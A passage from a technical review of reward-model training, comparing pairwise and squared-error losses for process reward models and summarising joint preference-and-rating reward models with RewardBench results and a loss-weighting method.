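If the search keeps only one partial solution, all the candidates share a prefix, but if it keeps three, the scorer must compare steps that follow different prefixes, and training on pairs doesn't put their scores on a common scale. On the entrance exam, a wider search improved accuracy for both scorers trained with squared error, as expected, but lowered it by 6.5 points for the scorer trained with the pairwise loss alone. On the MATH benchmark, with three partial solutions kept, that scorer reached 56.7%, compared with 67.2% for the one trained with both losses. Dropping the squared error also removed a stage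 of training, which may explain some of the difference between the scorers, but not why a wider search made results worse. Chen and colleagues also attribute the drop to comparisons across prefixes.

There is also evidence from chatbot reward models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear outputs on one language model. One output learns from preferences between answers, and the other predicts numerical ratings of single answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. If *h* is the model's internal representation of an answer, *w* the weights of the preference output, *V* those of the rating output and *u* the ratings, the loss is

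$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w^\top(h_{\text{preferred}}-h_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \big\lVert V^\top h - u\big\rVert^2.$$

The two terms can use different prompts and answers. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Preference pairs | Preference output, alone | Preference output, joint | Rating output, alone | Rating output, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
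| 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |

Both outputs improved, and the rating output improved more. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, the rating output rose from 66.0 to 79.9. But the joint model was trained on two datasets and each separate model on only one, so the gains reflect both the extra labels and the combined losses. Sharing one language model seems to matter, because averaging the scores of two separately trained models, which together had both kinds of label, did worse in best-of-N than the preference model alone.

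Zhang and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons. They prove that accurate scores imply accurate preferences. For example, a mean squared error of 0.04 in the scores limits the average error in predicted preference probabilities to about 0.07. The reverse isn't true, because the scores can shift without changing the preferences. They also prove that joint training lowers the error of both outputs when there is enough data. That proof assumes that the same setting of the shared model is best for both tasks, so it mainly shows that more data about the same parameters helps. It doesn't show that a PRM would gain from applying two losses to one set of step labels.

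BioPRM did combine the losses on one set of labels, by adding a ranking term with a weight of 0.10 to its classification loss. Lee and colleagues instead choose the weight from the data. They train on

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{point}} + w\,L_{\text{diff}},$$

after halving the difference loss to put both on the same scale. In the example with the easy and hard problems, pointwise regression gives a gap of −0.1 and differencing gives 0.2, and the mixture gives −0.1 + 0.3*w*. The order is right when *w* is above one third, but equal weights give a gap of only 0.05. A small ranking term may therefore leave most of the bias in place.

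To choose *w*, they held out whole contexts and measured how well each mixture predicted the reward differences within them. In the simulation, this came close to the better of the two pure losses whenever both settings appeared within the same contexts. It failed when no context contained both, because the held-out contexts then lacked the same comparisons that the training data lacked. Held-out differences are a suitable test only for choosing among next steps, so a developer who needs a threshold for accepting single steps should also check the mixture on held-out labels.
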